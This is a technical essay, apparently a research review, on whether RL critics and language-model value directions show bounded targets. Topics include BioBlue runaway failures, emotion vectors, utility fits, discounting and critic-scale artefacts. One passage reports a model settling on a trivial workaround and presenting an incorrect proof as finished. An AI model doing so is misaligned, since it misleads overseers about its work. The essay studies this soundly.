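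### What the critics could have shown

Metoyer published no value curves for these agents, so his experiments test whether learning follows a target but not whether a critic shows one. In an earlier round of the project, he saw the value estimate rise with the agent's needs and concluded that the critic preferred the key-dropping habit. He later withdrew that conclusion because the starting drive $D_0$ is part of the return for every agent, including those that solve the task, so a needier agent has more relief ahead of it. The same effect puts a dip at the setpoint when reward depends on the change. Metoyer's mistake shows that even someone who knows the reward well can easily misread a value curve.

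It would still be worth plotting the critic's estimate against the level of need. The replayed agents with a reset collected about 0.7 of discounted satiation reward when they started with all three needs at 0.5, so an accurate critic should give an estimate roughly 0.7 higher in that state than in the same state with every need at zero. The curve would fall as the needs were met and reach its lowest point at the target, as the theory predicts.

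But the agent would still be choosing nearly at random. A critic can accurately predict the return of an agent that has learned almost nothing, so the curve would show that the critic had learned the target but wouldn't show that the agent was aiming for it.

### Language models told to hold a level

A designer can also give a target in words. In *BioBlue*, a set of simple tests, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025, revised 2026) asked language models to keep a quantity near a target of 100. At each step the model sees the current level and replies with the number of units to consume. A random change then moves the level up or down. The model can't consume a negative amount, so if the level is too high it has to reply with zero and wait. It also sees a text reward that gets worse when the level moves too far from the target in either direction.

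Two small models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, attempted each task in ten trials of 100 steps. Both mostly kept a single quantity near its target, but they often failed when they had to regulate two independent quantities. In these failures, they handled both quantities well for a while and then started consuming far too much of one.

In one trial, GPT-4o mini held both quantities close to 100 for about 40 steps, but the second then rose and ended 227 above its target. In another, its requests for the second quantity went 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 and kept growing, with a few interruptions, to 325, and that quantity finished almost 11,000 above its target. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's published example, which is much milder, the model replied with almost nothing but 0 and 7, and one quantity stayed about 15 above its target for a while.

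Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no failure rates by model because they wanted to classify the failures, not rank the models. The project's code repository, levitation-opensource's *BioBlue*, describes both models as having "generally succeeded" with one target and failed with two, GPT-4o mini "sometimes extremely". Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that some trials went well to the end, but a model that had started to run away usually didn't recover. They also warn against averaging over trials, because if the first quantity runs away in one trial and the second in another, the average makes the model look balanced.

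Pihlakas and Kuriakose consider the possibility that models fall back on unlimited maximisation when a task becomes difficult. If so, the target was only an instruction added on top of an open-ended tendency. They also consider that the models may have been copying themselves, since each prompt contained all their earlier replies and language models are good at continuing patterns.

The published numbers fit copying better. The instructions said the supply was unlimited, so a model maximizing the quantity could have requested a million units at once. GPT-4o mini instead raised its request by five at a time, as if continuing a number sequence. In the trial that ended 227 above the target, its last ten requests for the second quantity counted down 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 3, although the right answer was zero throughout. The first quantity stayed close to its target in both trials, so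 the model hadn't stopped tracking targets altogether.

In a task about harvesting food that regrows, GPT-4o mini showed the same kind of repetition, taking 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation for dozens of steps. It can't have been maximising, because the food supply had reached its upper limit and the model could have taken more.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that training may teach models to add up several goals in a simple weighted sum, so that doing very well on one makes up for neglecting another. This could explain the results of another task, in which each model divided ten units per step between two quantities with diminishing rewards. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten into the first quantity for most of the run and finished with 1,076 of one and 154 of the other. But a weighted sum doesn't explain well why a model would run past a target, because when both goals are bounded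 and the supply is unlimited, the sum is still highest with both levels on target, and every extra unit of the second quantity lowers it.

A later version of *BioBlue* leans towards copying as the explanation, hypothesizing that the models increasingly follow the pattern of their recent replies instead of the original instructions. It is unclear why this happens only with more than one goal, since the model also saw its own past replies in the one-target task and mostly kept to the target.

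A researcher could separate the two explanations by taking a runaway trial, deleting the message history and showing the model only its instructions and the current levels. The current levels contain everything the model needs to answer correctly, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose note that the tasks don't strictly require the history. If the second quantity is 300 above its target and the model now replies with zero, the earlier replies were causing the behaviour. If it still asks for 20, copying them can't be the reason, and an underlying tendency to maximise becomes more plausible.

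## How do value directions in language models respond to larger amounts?

When GPT-4o mini let a quantity climb thousands of units past its target of 100, the experimenters could see the model's requests but not its internal estimate of the result's value. Without a critic to supply that estimate, researchers look for value directions, using a search similar to the one that found value neurons in mathematics models. Plotting the reading along such a direction against the number in a prompt would give a value curve. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 did something close to this, but none set a target and looked for a plateau beyond it, so their results are only indirect evidence about bounded objectives.

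### Fear and the size of a dose

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted directions called emotion vectors for 171 emotions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who feels it. To compute each vector, the researchers averaged the model's activations over those stories, starting from the 50th token, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed the main ways in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text.

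To check that the vectors respond to meaning rather than surface wording, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote prompts that differ only in a number. In one, a user writes "I just took X mg of tylenol for my back pain", and X goes from a safe dose to a dangerous one. Just before the model's reply, they measured how closely its activations aligned with each vector, on a scale where 1 means they point exactly along it. The published curves cover four vectors (afraid, happy, sad and calm) in six scenarios. The reading for fear rises with the dose, and also with the number of hours someone has gone without food or drink. All the readings stay within about 0.08 of zero. The procedure is almost the same as plotting a value curve, but the researchers did not use it to find where a response levels off.

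They also linked the vectors to the model's preferences. The model chose between activities two at a time, from a set of 64, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more tended to score lower (−0.74).

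The next step was steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. Adding the "blissful" vector to the activations for an activity's description raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 212 points means winning about 77% of comparisons. So the vectors affect the model's stated preferences. But the scores compare kinds of activity, so a score for formatting tables doesn't show how many tables would be enough.

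### Why a rank correlation misses a plateau

Hong (2026), in *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, repeated the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The number test again used six prompts and four emotions, with Tylenol doses from 500 to 8,000 mg. For each of the 24 combinations, Hong calculated the Spearman correlation between the number and the reading. The correlation had the expected sign in 19 combinations and an absolute value above 0.7 in 20, so at least one strong correlation had the wrong sign.

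A Spearman correlation compares only rank order. It equals 1 whenever each larger number comes with a larger reading, even if the reading barely rises after the first few amounts. Suppose a researcher takes readings at the ten even amounts from 2 to 20. The open-ended goals q and log q both score 1. The threshold min(q, 10) scores 0.89, although it is flat for more than half of the range. A little random noise on the flat stretch lowers this to about 0.79 on average, which would still count as strong. A setpoint at ten scores −0.28, which would look like a weak downward trend. The replication shows that readings usually move with the number, but its scores don't distinguish a plateau from a steady rise.

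Steering also worked differently in Llama. Vectors associated with higher preference scores tended to lower those scores when Hong added them to the activations. The correlation between a vector's association with preference and its steering effect was −0.96, compared with +0.85 in Claude. The changes were tiny for a model whose scores span about 690 points. Adding "content" lowered scores by 4.6 points, and adding "hostile" raised them by 0.7. Hong attributes the reversal to safety training, because positive vectors made Llama rate unsafe activities much lower. A direction can predict a model's preferences without shifting them the same way, so steering has to be tested separately in each new model.

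### Pain from one to ten

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, varied a stated intensity through every whole number from 1 to 10. Google's Gemma-2-9B-it had to choose 1, 2 or 3, and received that many points. In some prompts, choosing 3 would also bring a momentary pain of the stated intensity. In others, choosing 2 would bring pleasure. The model almost never chose 3 when it carried any pain. A plot of how often it chose 3 against pain intensity would be nearly flat, but only because the rate was already too close to zero at intensity 1 to fall much further.

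The researchers found a direction by subtracting the average activations for pain prompts from the average for pleasure prompts. Pushing activations along it shifted the model's preference between 2 and 3, most strongly at layer 14. They examined the first 16 of the model's 42 layers. They also trained linear probes to read the intensity and report that the probes did well.

That success is less informative than it sounds. The probes had to predict a number from −10 for the worst pain to +10 for the greatest pleasure. With equal numbers of prompts at each level, a probe that distinguished pain from pleasure but did not detect intensity would predict −5.5 for every pain prompt and +5.5 for every pleasure prompt, which would explain 79% of the variation. Distinguishing pain from pleasure is easy because the prompts contain those words. Bianco and Shiller also scored the probes on the same prompts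 they had trained them on, and they caution that the results describe only what is accessible within this task.

Even a perfect score would show only that the model represents the stated number. The output of a probe trained to predict intensity from 1 to 10 will rise steadily whether or not a pain of 9 matters more to the model than a pain of 5. The pain–pleasure direction would be a better measure because it can be found without labelling the prompts by intensity. The researcher could plot the reading along that direction at each intensity level, separately for pain and pleasure.

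### A direction for how well things are going

The maze study by Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, offers something closer to a value estimate. They found nearly opposite directions for reward and punishment, and they interpret the line between them as the model's estimate of how well or badly it is doing relative to its goals. Steering towards the punished end made models doubt their answers, backtrack and refuse requests. Readings along this line were also higher after right answers than after wrong ones on questions unrelated to the maze.

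These answers are only right or wrong, however, so the questions give the reading just two levels. The mazes have three, because each tile carries a reward, a penalty or a very small penalty. The activations for routes that ended on a tile with a very small penalty lay between the other two groups, though the three groups formed more of a triangle than a straight line. That order is sensible, but it is little evidence of how the activations would change with a second or a tenth reward.

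When a reader asked whether the axis also tracks how much reward a whole route earns, Han said this was unknown but expected a test to separate high-reward routes from low-reward ones. Like a rank correlation, that result would not show the shape of the curve. The effects largely persisted when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples instead of rewards, so the axis may have more to do with a general idea of success than with the reward in the maze.

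A later post, *desiderata for functional welfare experiments on llms*, argues that the axis combines the model's monitoring of whether it is succeeding with its reactions to failure, such as excessive self-doubt. This could produce a misleading plateau. Once things are going well, there is no failure to react to, so the part of the reading that reflects those reactions might stay flat as the amount grows. It would stay just as flat for an agent with an open-ended goal that was gaining units as fast as it could.

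### Utilities that follow a logarithm

Choices provide another way to study amounts. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described two outcomes at a time, such as receiving a kayak and a fall in global poverty, and asked language models which they would prefer. They gave each outcome a utility with a mean m and a standard deviation s, and fitted these numbers to the choices. The probability that the model prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 is then

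$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

where Φ turns the number in brackets into a probability using the normal distribution. If the two means are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time. If they differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, it picks the better outcome 76% of the time.

A researcher could use the same method to measure something close to the advantage of adding, by offering a model a choice between fifteen units and sixteen. A model with a threshold at ten should split its choices evenly, while one with a setpoint at ten should choose fifteen more often. A model indifferent to the amount might still have a general bias toward larger numbers, so the researcher would also have to test its choices between numbers that carry no benefit.

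Mazeika and colleagues did ask about amounts, including numbers of human lives and years of healthy life for particular people. They fitted each good X with the curve

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

where N is the amount, and report that the curve often fits very well, including for OpenAI's GPT-4o. When $a_X$ is positive, this is the logarithmic goal again, which flattens but never stops rising, so a model with this utility has an open-ended objective.

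This formula cannot produce a rise followed by a plateau, whatever its settings. The researchers also dropped any good whose average squared error was above 0.05, which could have removed exactly the goods with a target. Suppose a model's utility for 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units is 0, 1, 2, 2 and 2. The best logarithmic curve has an error of 0.14, so the researchers would drop the good. If the utilities are half as large, the error is only 0.035 and they would keep it. The fitted curve then predicts a gain of 0.25 from every further tenfold increase, although the true gain is zero.

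The close fits are still some evidence against a target within the amounts the researchers tried, because a pronounced plateau would have made the fits poor. But a shallow plateau could have gone undetected. The researchers could check for one by refitting the same choices with a curve that can level off, starting with the goods they dropped.

The study's best-known results, its exchange rates between goods, depend on these curves. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. If a good had a target amount, there would be no exchange rate above that amount, because no number of extra units would make up for losing anything else.

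### A zero point is not a target

In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the method to conversations. They showed a model two transcripts, laid out as though it had taken part in both, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They also trained linear probes to predict the resulting utilities from the activations of twelve models. Williams (2026) reports the results in *Do bots feel bad?*, a philosophical review of the evidence for pleasant and unpleasant states in language models. The probes predicted 82.9% of the choices correctly, compared with 84.6% for utilities fitted directly to the choices. The activations therefore contain nearly everything the fitted utilities capture, and a probe can read it before anyone asks the model to compare experiences.

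Ren and colleagues also estimate a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones. Positive personal reflection scores +2.30, coding +0.70, tedious tasks −0.33, and a user's attempt to bypass the model's safety training −1.63. Zero should not be treated as the point where the model stops seeking more. When reward depends on the level, the threshold agent in the store has a positive value both at five units, where it still seeks more, and at fifteen, where it doesn't.

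Like those in the Claude study, the scores in Ren and colleagues' study compare different kinds of things, not different amounts of the same thing. They report that thanking a model raises its wellbeing, so a natural extension would be to compare otherwise identical conversations with one, five or fifty thank-yous. They searched for the top of the scale by training a system to write text that a model would prefer as strongly as possible. One such text, for Qwen 2.5 72B, lists sunlight, fresh bread and good friends. In contrived comparisons, models chose texts of this kind over saving a human life. Ordinary conversations evidently don't reach the top of the scale, but the search varied the wording and not the amount of anything, so it doesn't show where more of one thing would stop raising the score.

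Some probes would be easy to test over a range of amounts. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes a probe that predicts a task's utility from the model's activations for that task alone, although the utilities come from choices between pairs. A researcher could prompt the model to sort ten files, a hundred files and so on, and plot the probe's output.

It is hard to tell whether a model uses the direction that a probe reads. Williams discusses an experiment by Gilg and colleagues in which steering along such a direction made one model choose tasks it would otherwise have rejected. But removing the direction left that model's ordinary choices essentially unchanged, and steering had no effect in a larger model. The direction is probably only part of what determines the choice, so other parts of the model could still lead it to favour larger amounts after the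 probe's reading has levelled off.

### Whose goal does the curve describe?

Williams accepts that these studies found internal states that vary from negative to positive and respond sensibly to situations, but he argues that the states might not be pleasure or displeasure, even in a purely functional sense. They could be preferences, judgements about what is valuable, beliefs about how somebody feels, or part of a role the model is playing.

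Not all of these alternatives are a problem when the aim is to find a target. A direction that encodes preferences and no pleasure is even better for this purpose, because a target depends on what an agent prefers. Value judgements are more of a problem. Williams gives the example of believing that 10,000 deaths are worse than 1,000. A model could represent that belief perfectly, and produce a smooth curve with no plateau, without doing anything to prevent any deaths.

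The Claude vectors are especially open to this objection. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model uses the same emotion vectors for itself, the user and fictional characters. The fear that rises with a Tylenol dose could be the user's, or a typical reader's reaction. An assistant that wanted its user to be safe would show the same rise, so we can't tell from the curve whether the assistant wants this.

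Suppose the reading for "calm" peaked at a dose of 1,000 mg, because less would leave the user in pain and more would become risky. The peak would look just like a setpoint, but it would come from medical knowledge in the training text. Readings for money could mislead in a similar way. People describe their first 10,000 dollars as life-changing but hardly notice the same sum on top of ten million, so the readings from a model that had learned how people think would level off as the amount grew. An agent built on that model might still collect money without limit.

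Some systems that show this kind of ordering don't pursue anything. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023) looked for human wellbeing in embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. In some models, the single direction along which the embeddings varied most did about as well at judging wellbeing as a version of BERT, an older language model, that was trained for the task. The models included SentenceTransformers, which turn sentences into embeddings and take no actions.

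Role-play also makes value estimates harder to interpret. Williams points out that asking a model which experience made it happier presupposes that it can be happy, and might lead it to play a character who can. Preference directions also change with the character a model adopts. A model's curve for money might never flatten when it plays a miser, but level off at the price of a meal when it plays a monk. Even if both curves are accurate, they don't show what the model does in its usual role.

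In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) questions whether emotion vectors represent emotion. On this view, a model represents features of its situation, such as how few options remain or whether anyone is watching, and emotion vectors respond to these features because people describe such situations in emotional language. Peiris draws on Anthropic's published tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one test, as the model tried to prove something unprovable, the reading on the "desperate" vector rose, then fell when the model settled on a trivial workaround. The "satisfied" reading rose as the model presented an incorrect proof.

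In this episode, the "satisfied" vector tracked whether the model had reached an answer that looked finished, not whether it had succeeded, so it may be a poor sign that an agent has had enough. If Peiris is right, the Tylenol curve might also flatten simply because doubling a dose that is already an emergency barely changes the user's situation. Peiris presents this reading as a hypothesis and proposes running the emotion probes on episodes that Anthropic had analysed only with other tools.

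### A number sweep with a stated target

A language model could manage the imaginary store from the earlier examples. Each prompt would state how many units are in stock, give an instruction, and offer a free delivery of five more units. The stock would range from 0 to 40 in steps of five, plus 60 and 80. Five instructions, each worded in twenty ways, would make 1,100 prompts in total. The table shows what to expect from a direction that follows the model's goal.

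| Instruction | Reading as the stock grows | Accept five more at 20 units? |
|---|---|---|
| Hold at least 10; extras bring no benefit | Rises to 10, then stays flat | No preference |
| Hold exactly 10 | Peaks at 10 | No |
| Hold at least 30; extras bring no benefit | Rises to 30, then stays flat | Yes |
| Hold exactly 30 | Peaks at 30 | Yes |
| Hold as many as possible | Rises throughout | Yes |

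These shapes assume that the direction behaves like a value estimate for reward that depends on the level. If it instead tracks the improvement still to come, the peaks should turn into dips. The researcher would have to fix the direction beforehand, using stories, mazes or choices between unrelated tasks, so that a plateau couldn't result from fitting the direction to the store itself.

As with the retrained agents, the most useful comparison is between two targets, here ten and thirty. If the bend moves with the target, it can't come from something about the number ten, such as how often it appears in text. The last instruction, to hold as many units as possible, shows whether the reading can keep rising. If the reading levels off at 20 units even then, a flat stretch under the other instructions is only weak evidence of a bounded goal.

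The researcher would repeat the prompts with a different manager to find out whose goal the direction tracks. Maria would run the store under the same five instructions, and the model would only translate a note about the store. If the curves came out the same, the direction would be tracking whether a goal had been met, regardless of whose it was. This result seems likely for emotion vectors, given how freely Claude reuses them.

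Steering could then test whether the model acts on the reading. When the model holds five units, the researcher would raise the reading to its usual level at ten and see whether the model still accepts the delivery. If the model relies on the reading and has been told to hold at least ten units, it should become less likely to accept. The same steering should make much less difference when the instruction is to hold as many as possible, because a higher reading doesn't mean that the goal has been met. If the model turned down the delivery under both instructions, the steering might simply be making it refuse things, as steering along the welfare axis can.

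A model could pass all these tests by following the instruction, so they wouldn't show whether a target learned from rewards looks the same inside the network. To test this, researchers could adapt the mazes so that each contains ten rewarding tiles. One model would earn a reward for every tile, and another only for the first three. The prompts would state how many tiles the model had collected, but not the limit. Both models would train on the full range from zero to ten tiles. The researchers would then give them identical prompts and compare how the reading changes from the fourth tile onwards.

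## Can discounting or the measuring scale produce a false plateau?

Both discounting and the measuring scale can produce a false plateau. In the proposed maze experiment, the reading for the model rewarded for every tile might also stop rising after a few tiles. Discounting may leave the more distant tiles with too little value to raise the reading much, or the readout may have reached its maximum. In either case, the plateau would not show that the model had enough tiles.

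### Coins that are too far away to matter

Suppose an agent wants every coin it can get and picks up one coin per step, starting now. A coin that it picks up after t steps adds $\gamma^t$ to its value, so a world with N coins is worth

$$V(N) = 1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{N-1} = \frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma}$$

| Coins available | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
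| 20 | 8.8 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| 50 | 9.95 | 39.5 | 48.8 |
| 200 | 10.0 | 86.6 | 181.4 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, going from 50 coins to 200 raises the value by only 0.05. With γ at 0.999, the same change raises it by 133. The agent has no target number of coins in either case.

The amounts in this table are coins available, whereas the curves for the store used units held. A researcher who shows a critic pictures with more and more coins and labels the axis "amount" could easily mistake the bend for a target of about thirty coins.

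The last row of the table is an example of a general limit. If no single step can earn more than $r_{\max}$, the value can't exceed

$$r_{\max} + \gamma r_{\max} + \gamma^2 r_{\max} + \dots = \frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

With discounting, any agent whose reward per step is limited has a bounded value estimate, even one that would collect coins forever, so a bounded estimate is no evidence of a bounded goal. The value estimate of the open-ended agent in the store could keep rising only because its reward at each step grew with its stock.

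### Telling a short horizon from a target

If discounting causes a bend, changing γ moves it. For the coin collector, the value reaches 95% of its ceiling at 29 coins when γ is 0.9 and at 299 coins when γ is 0.99. The bend also depends on how fast the agent collects. If each coin takes five steps, those numbers fall to 6 and 60.

An agent that wants only ten coins has a value curve that goes flat at exactly ten coins, whatever γ is and however long each coin takes. But discounting can make this limit hard to see. With γ at 0.9 and five steps per coin, the capped agent's value levels off at 2.43 and the uncapped agent's at 2.44. A real critic would probably not be accurate enough to distinguish them.

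Before running any test, a researcher can work out where discounting alone would flatten the curve. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) lists the standard settings for DreamerV3, a widely used agent that learns by simulating the results of its actions. Its discount horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is 333 steps, so γ is about 0.997. At that setting, rewards beyond the first thousand steps or so make up only 5% of the ceiling. If coins are twenty steps apart, the curve will look nearly flat after about fifty coins.

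Retraining the agent with a different γ is the obvious next test, but it can also change what the agent does. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork where the left path yields a reward of 10 immediately. The right path yields 0, then 50, then −50, so its discounted value is $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$. An agent goes right if γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72, and left otherwise. If retraining changes the agent's route, the bend could move for that reason alone.

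It's better to compare value estimates that use different discount factors but describe the same behaviour. The agent that Samiei and colleagues built allows this because it learns a separate estimate for each of several discount factors, all for the single policy it follows. One of their tasks is also suitable. In it, the agent forages in a grid for up to 40 rewards worth 1 each, and the researchers can change how many there are and how widely they are spread. They used the task to study performance, and found that the best discount factor rose from 0.938 to 0.969 when the rewards were more spread out. To plot value curves, they would need to add the number of rewards left to what the agent observes, because its estimates depend only on its position and the direction it faces.

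Neural networks can also learn values over several horizons at once. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) found in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* that this often improved a strong game-playing agent. They also studied hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt) and seems to describe people and animals better than exponential discounting does. With k = 1, worlds with 10, 20 and 50 coins are worth 2.9, 3.6 and 4.5. This curve bends sharply but, like a logarithm, has no upper limit.

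The advantage of adding, the test that separated the goals in the store, also works here. Picking up a coin now instead of waiting one step is worth

$$V(N) - \gamma V(N) = 1 - \gamma^N$$

With 50 coins available and γ at 0.9, the value of collecting a coin now is 0.995 higher than the value of waiting one step. Adding a fifty-first coin raises the value by only 0.005, even if the coin is at the agent's feet, because the agent still collects only one per step. So the researcher has to compare collecting and waiting in the same world. For a capped agent that already holds its ten coins, the difference between the two actions is zero.

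### Clipped rewards

Training often limits the size of rewards. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that DQN, an early deep-learning agent for Atari games, clips every reward to between −1 and 1 because scores differ so much from game to game. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) describes an agent with clipped rewards as "blind to large reward events". Clipping can therefore change which behaviour is best. In the bowling example from *Observe and Look Further* (2018), an agent whose reward is the number of pins it hits does best by hitting all of them, but after clipping, hitting one pin is as good as hitting ten.

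In the store, clipping the open-ended reward on the level at 10 turns it into min(q, 10), which is the threshold reward. The resulting plateau is a real feature of the training reward, even if the designer wanted an agent with no target. If the reward on the change is clipped at 1, adding one unit still earns 1, so the agent still does best to add units forever, but it gains no more from a delivery of five units than from a delivery of one. A researcher who finds a plateau should therefore check the training code for clipping and see whether it limits the total amount or only the size of each gain.

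### Critics with a highest possible output

Some critics can't output a value above a fixed maximum. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) proposed that a critic predict the whole distribution of possible returns instead of only their average. Its method, C51, spreads 51 possible returns evenly over a fixed range, and the critic gives each one a probability. The value estimate is the probability-weighted average of these returns, so it can't leave the range. During training, the method moves any return outside the range to the nearest end.

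Suppose the critic's output range ends at 100 and it is learning the values of the open-ended agent in the store, with reward equal to the number of units and γ at 0.9. Its training target is the current reward plus 0.9 times its own estimate for the next state, which is at most 100. When that estimate is 100, the target is 10 + 90 = 100 at ten units and 15 + 90 = 105 at fifteen units, which training cuts to 100.

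Below ten units, the critic calculates its estimates backward from 100, as it did for the threshold agent, so the two curves are identical. At five units it gives 86.9 instead of the true 140, so the limit distorts the curve even where the estimates are well below 100. In general, a limit of $V_{\max}$ produces a false target at $(1-\gamma)V_{\max}$ units, so raising the limit to 200 would move the false target to twenty units.

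The advantage of adding is also misleading here. At fifteen units, the critic's estimates for adding and holding are both 100, so the advantage is zero. If the actor learns from these estimates, it gets no signal to add past ten, and the agent might really stop there. The scale's limit would then restrict the agent's behaviour, even though the reward would have kept rising with more units.

*Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes critics of this type as widely adopted and names SimbaV2 and BRC as recent examples. *FastTD3* (2025), a fast training method for simulated humanoid robots, also uses C51. *FastDSAC* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the right range for FastTD3 can differ between tasks when the rewards have different scales, and instead uses a bell-shaped distribution with no fixed range. *Variance-Averse n-Step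 Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (October 2026) still clips returns to a fixed range.

A fixed range does not cause a false plateau if it is wide enough. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) sets the bottom of its range at $-(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$, where T is the length of an episode. This is the coin formula with a minus sign, and gives the lowest possible return for an agent that loses at most 1 per step.

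Often nobody knows the range of returns in advance. Chang, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a narrow range cuts off extreme returns, while a wide one spreads a fixed number of bins too thinly to capture small differences. They have the critic learn the range instead. On some simulated robot tasks the range settled almost immediately, but on others it kept growing throughout training. If a fixed range is making value estimates level off, switching to a learned one should move or remove the plateau.

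Checking the critic's probabilities is quicker because it needs no retraining. If nearly all the probability is on the highest return the critic can represent, that limit is probably causing the plateau. If a critic's range goes up to 200 and its estimate levels off at 100, the limit is unlikely to be the cause.

### Compressed and rescaled values

Other critics can represent large values but compress them. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the paper that introduced DreamerV3, trains the critic to predict

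$$\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x| + 1)$$

and applies the inverse function to recover the value. For the open-ended agent in the store, the true values at 5, 10 and 15 units rise by 50 each time. The compressed values are 4.95, 5.25 and 5.48, which look like the start of a plateau. A researcher should therefore plot the recovered values. A linear probe on the critic's last layer needs the same care, because it may pick up the compressed scale.

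Recovering the values doesn't remove the loss of precision. The advantage of adding is 9 at every amount, but on the compressed scale it shrinks from 0.038 at 15 units to 0.0009 at 1,000, so a small error in the network's output could hide it. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) applies the same compression to what the agent observes. The critic then receives a compressed count of the units, so its inputs for neighbouring large amounts are almost the same.

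Many systems also rescale rewards as training goes on. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how SimbaV2 does this. It divides each reward by

$$\max\left(\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon},\; \frac{G_{\text{best}}}{G_{\max}}\right)$$

where σ² is the variance of the returns so far, ε is a small constant, $G_{\text{best}}$ is the largest return so far and $G_{\max}$ is the top of the critic's range. If the second term is the larger one, the top of the range always corresponds to the agent's best return so far.

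Rescaling the rewards as the best return grows can move a false bend during training. Suppose again that the top of the range is 100 and γ is 0.9. When the best return is 200, the system halves the rewards, and the false target in the store is at 20 units. When the best return reaches 400, the system quarters the rewards, and the false target moves to 40. A researcher can check for this by plotting the curve for several saved versions of the agent. A bend that rises in proportion to the best return is unlikely to be a real target.

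*Momba* (2026), a method for agents with several objectives, rescales each part of the reward by its own largest return. With this rescaling, a limit on the scale could put bends at different amounts for different resources. This weakens the argument that the two-resource agent's bends at its two known setpoints are unlikely to be an accident of the network.

Rescaling rewards can mislead even when the critic's output has no limit. Dividing all rewards by ten leaves the curve's shape unchanged, but it changes the result if the researcher calls the curve flat once another coin adds less than 0.01. With γ at 0.99, the coin collector's curve counts as flat at 459 coins before the change and at 230 after it. Comparing the slope at large amounts with the slope at small ones is safer. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) builds on DreamerV3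 and keeps its method of normalising returns, so the issue is still current.

### The same model can look satisfied or insatiable

Language models show the effect of the measuring scale very clearly. In October 2026, Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, reported what happened when they asked models how winning or losing sums of money would feel, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). The sums ran from £0.20 to £12. They fitted the ratings for gains with the curve

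$$v(x) = \beta x^{\rho}$$

where x is the sum and β is the rating for £1. If ρ is 1, doubling the money doubles the rating. If ρ is close to 0, the rating hardly depends on the sum. They fitted losses in the same way, with separate values of β and ρ.

When each question came in a separate prompt, all nine post-trained models had exponents between 0.01 and 0.37. The researchers also tested two of them, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, with all the sums in one prompt, and the exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. On the fitted curves, Kimi K2.5's rating rises from about 13 for a gain of £0.20 to 30 for £12 with separate prompts, and from about 1 to 50 with a single prompt. A researcher who used only separate prompts might conclude that the value the model places on money has nearly levelled off by £0.20.

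When the models rated one sum at a time but could see their earlier ratings, the exponents were in between, at 0.34 to 0.56. This is useful evidence because a prompt with a long list of sums also changes the format of the answer, and the format alone might lead a model to spread its ratings out. Marks and Vollberg found the same pattern when they asked about percentage changes in a share price, with exponents of 0.26 to 0.43 for single questions and 0.98 to 0.99 for joint ones.

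Some details suggest problems with the scale itself. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 at or near the maximum of +50, so it had little or no room to rate larger gains higher. Marks and Vollberg suggest trying scales without limits. In the joint condition, GPT-5 nano sometimes repeated the sum as its rating, which would produce a perfectly straight line. Removing these answers did not change the overall conclusions.

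The models' choices followed the amounts of money much more closely than their single ratings did. A model with an exponent of 0.2 that always chose the higher expected rating would take 38 pence for certain over a coin flip between £12 and nothing, because it would rate 38 pence just over half as high as £12. But Kimi K2.5, whose exponent for gains was 0.2, was one of five models that took the gamble in 94.3% to 99.9% of cases where the gamble had the higher expected value. Across the tests, a model's own ratings did not reliably explain its choices better than the amounts of money did.

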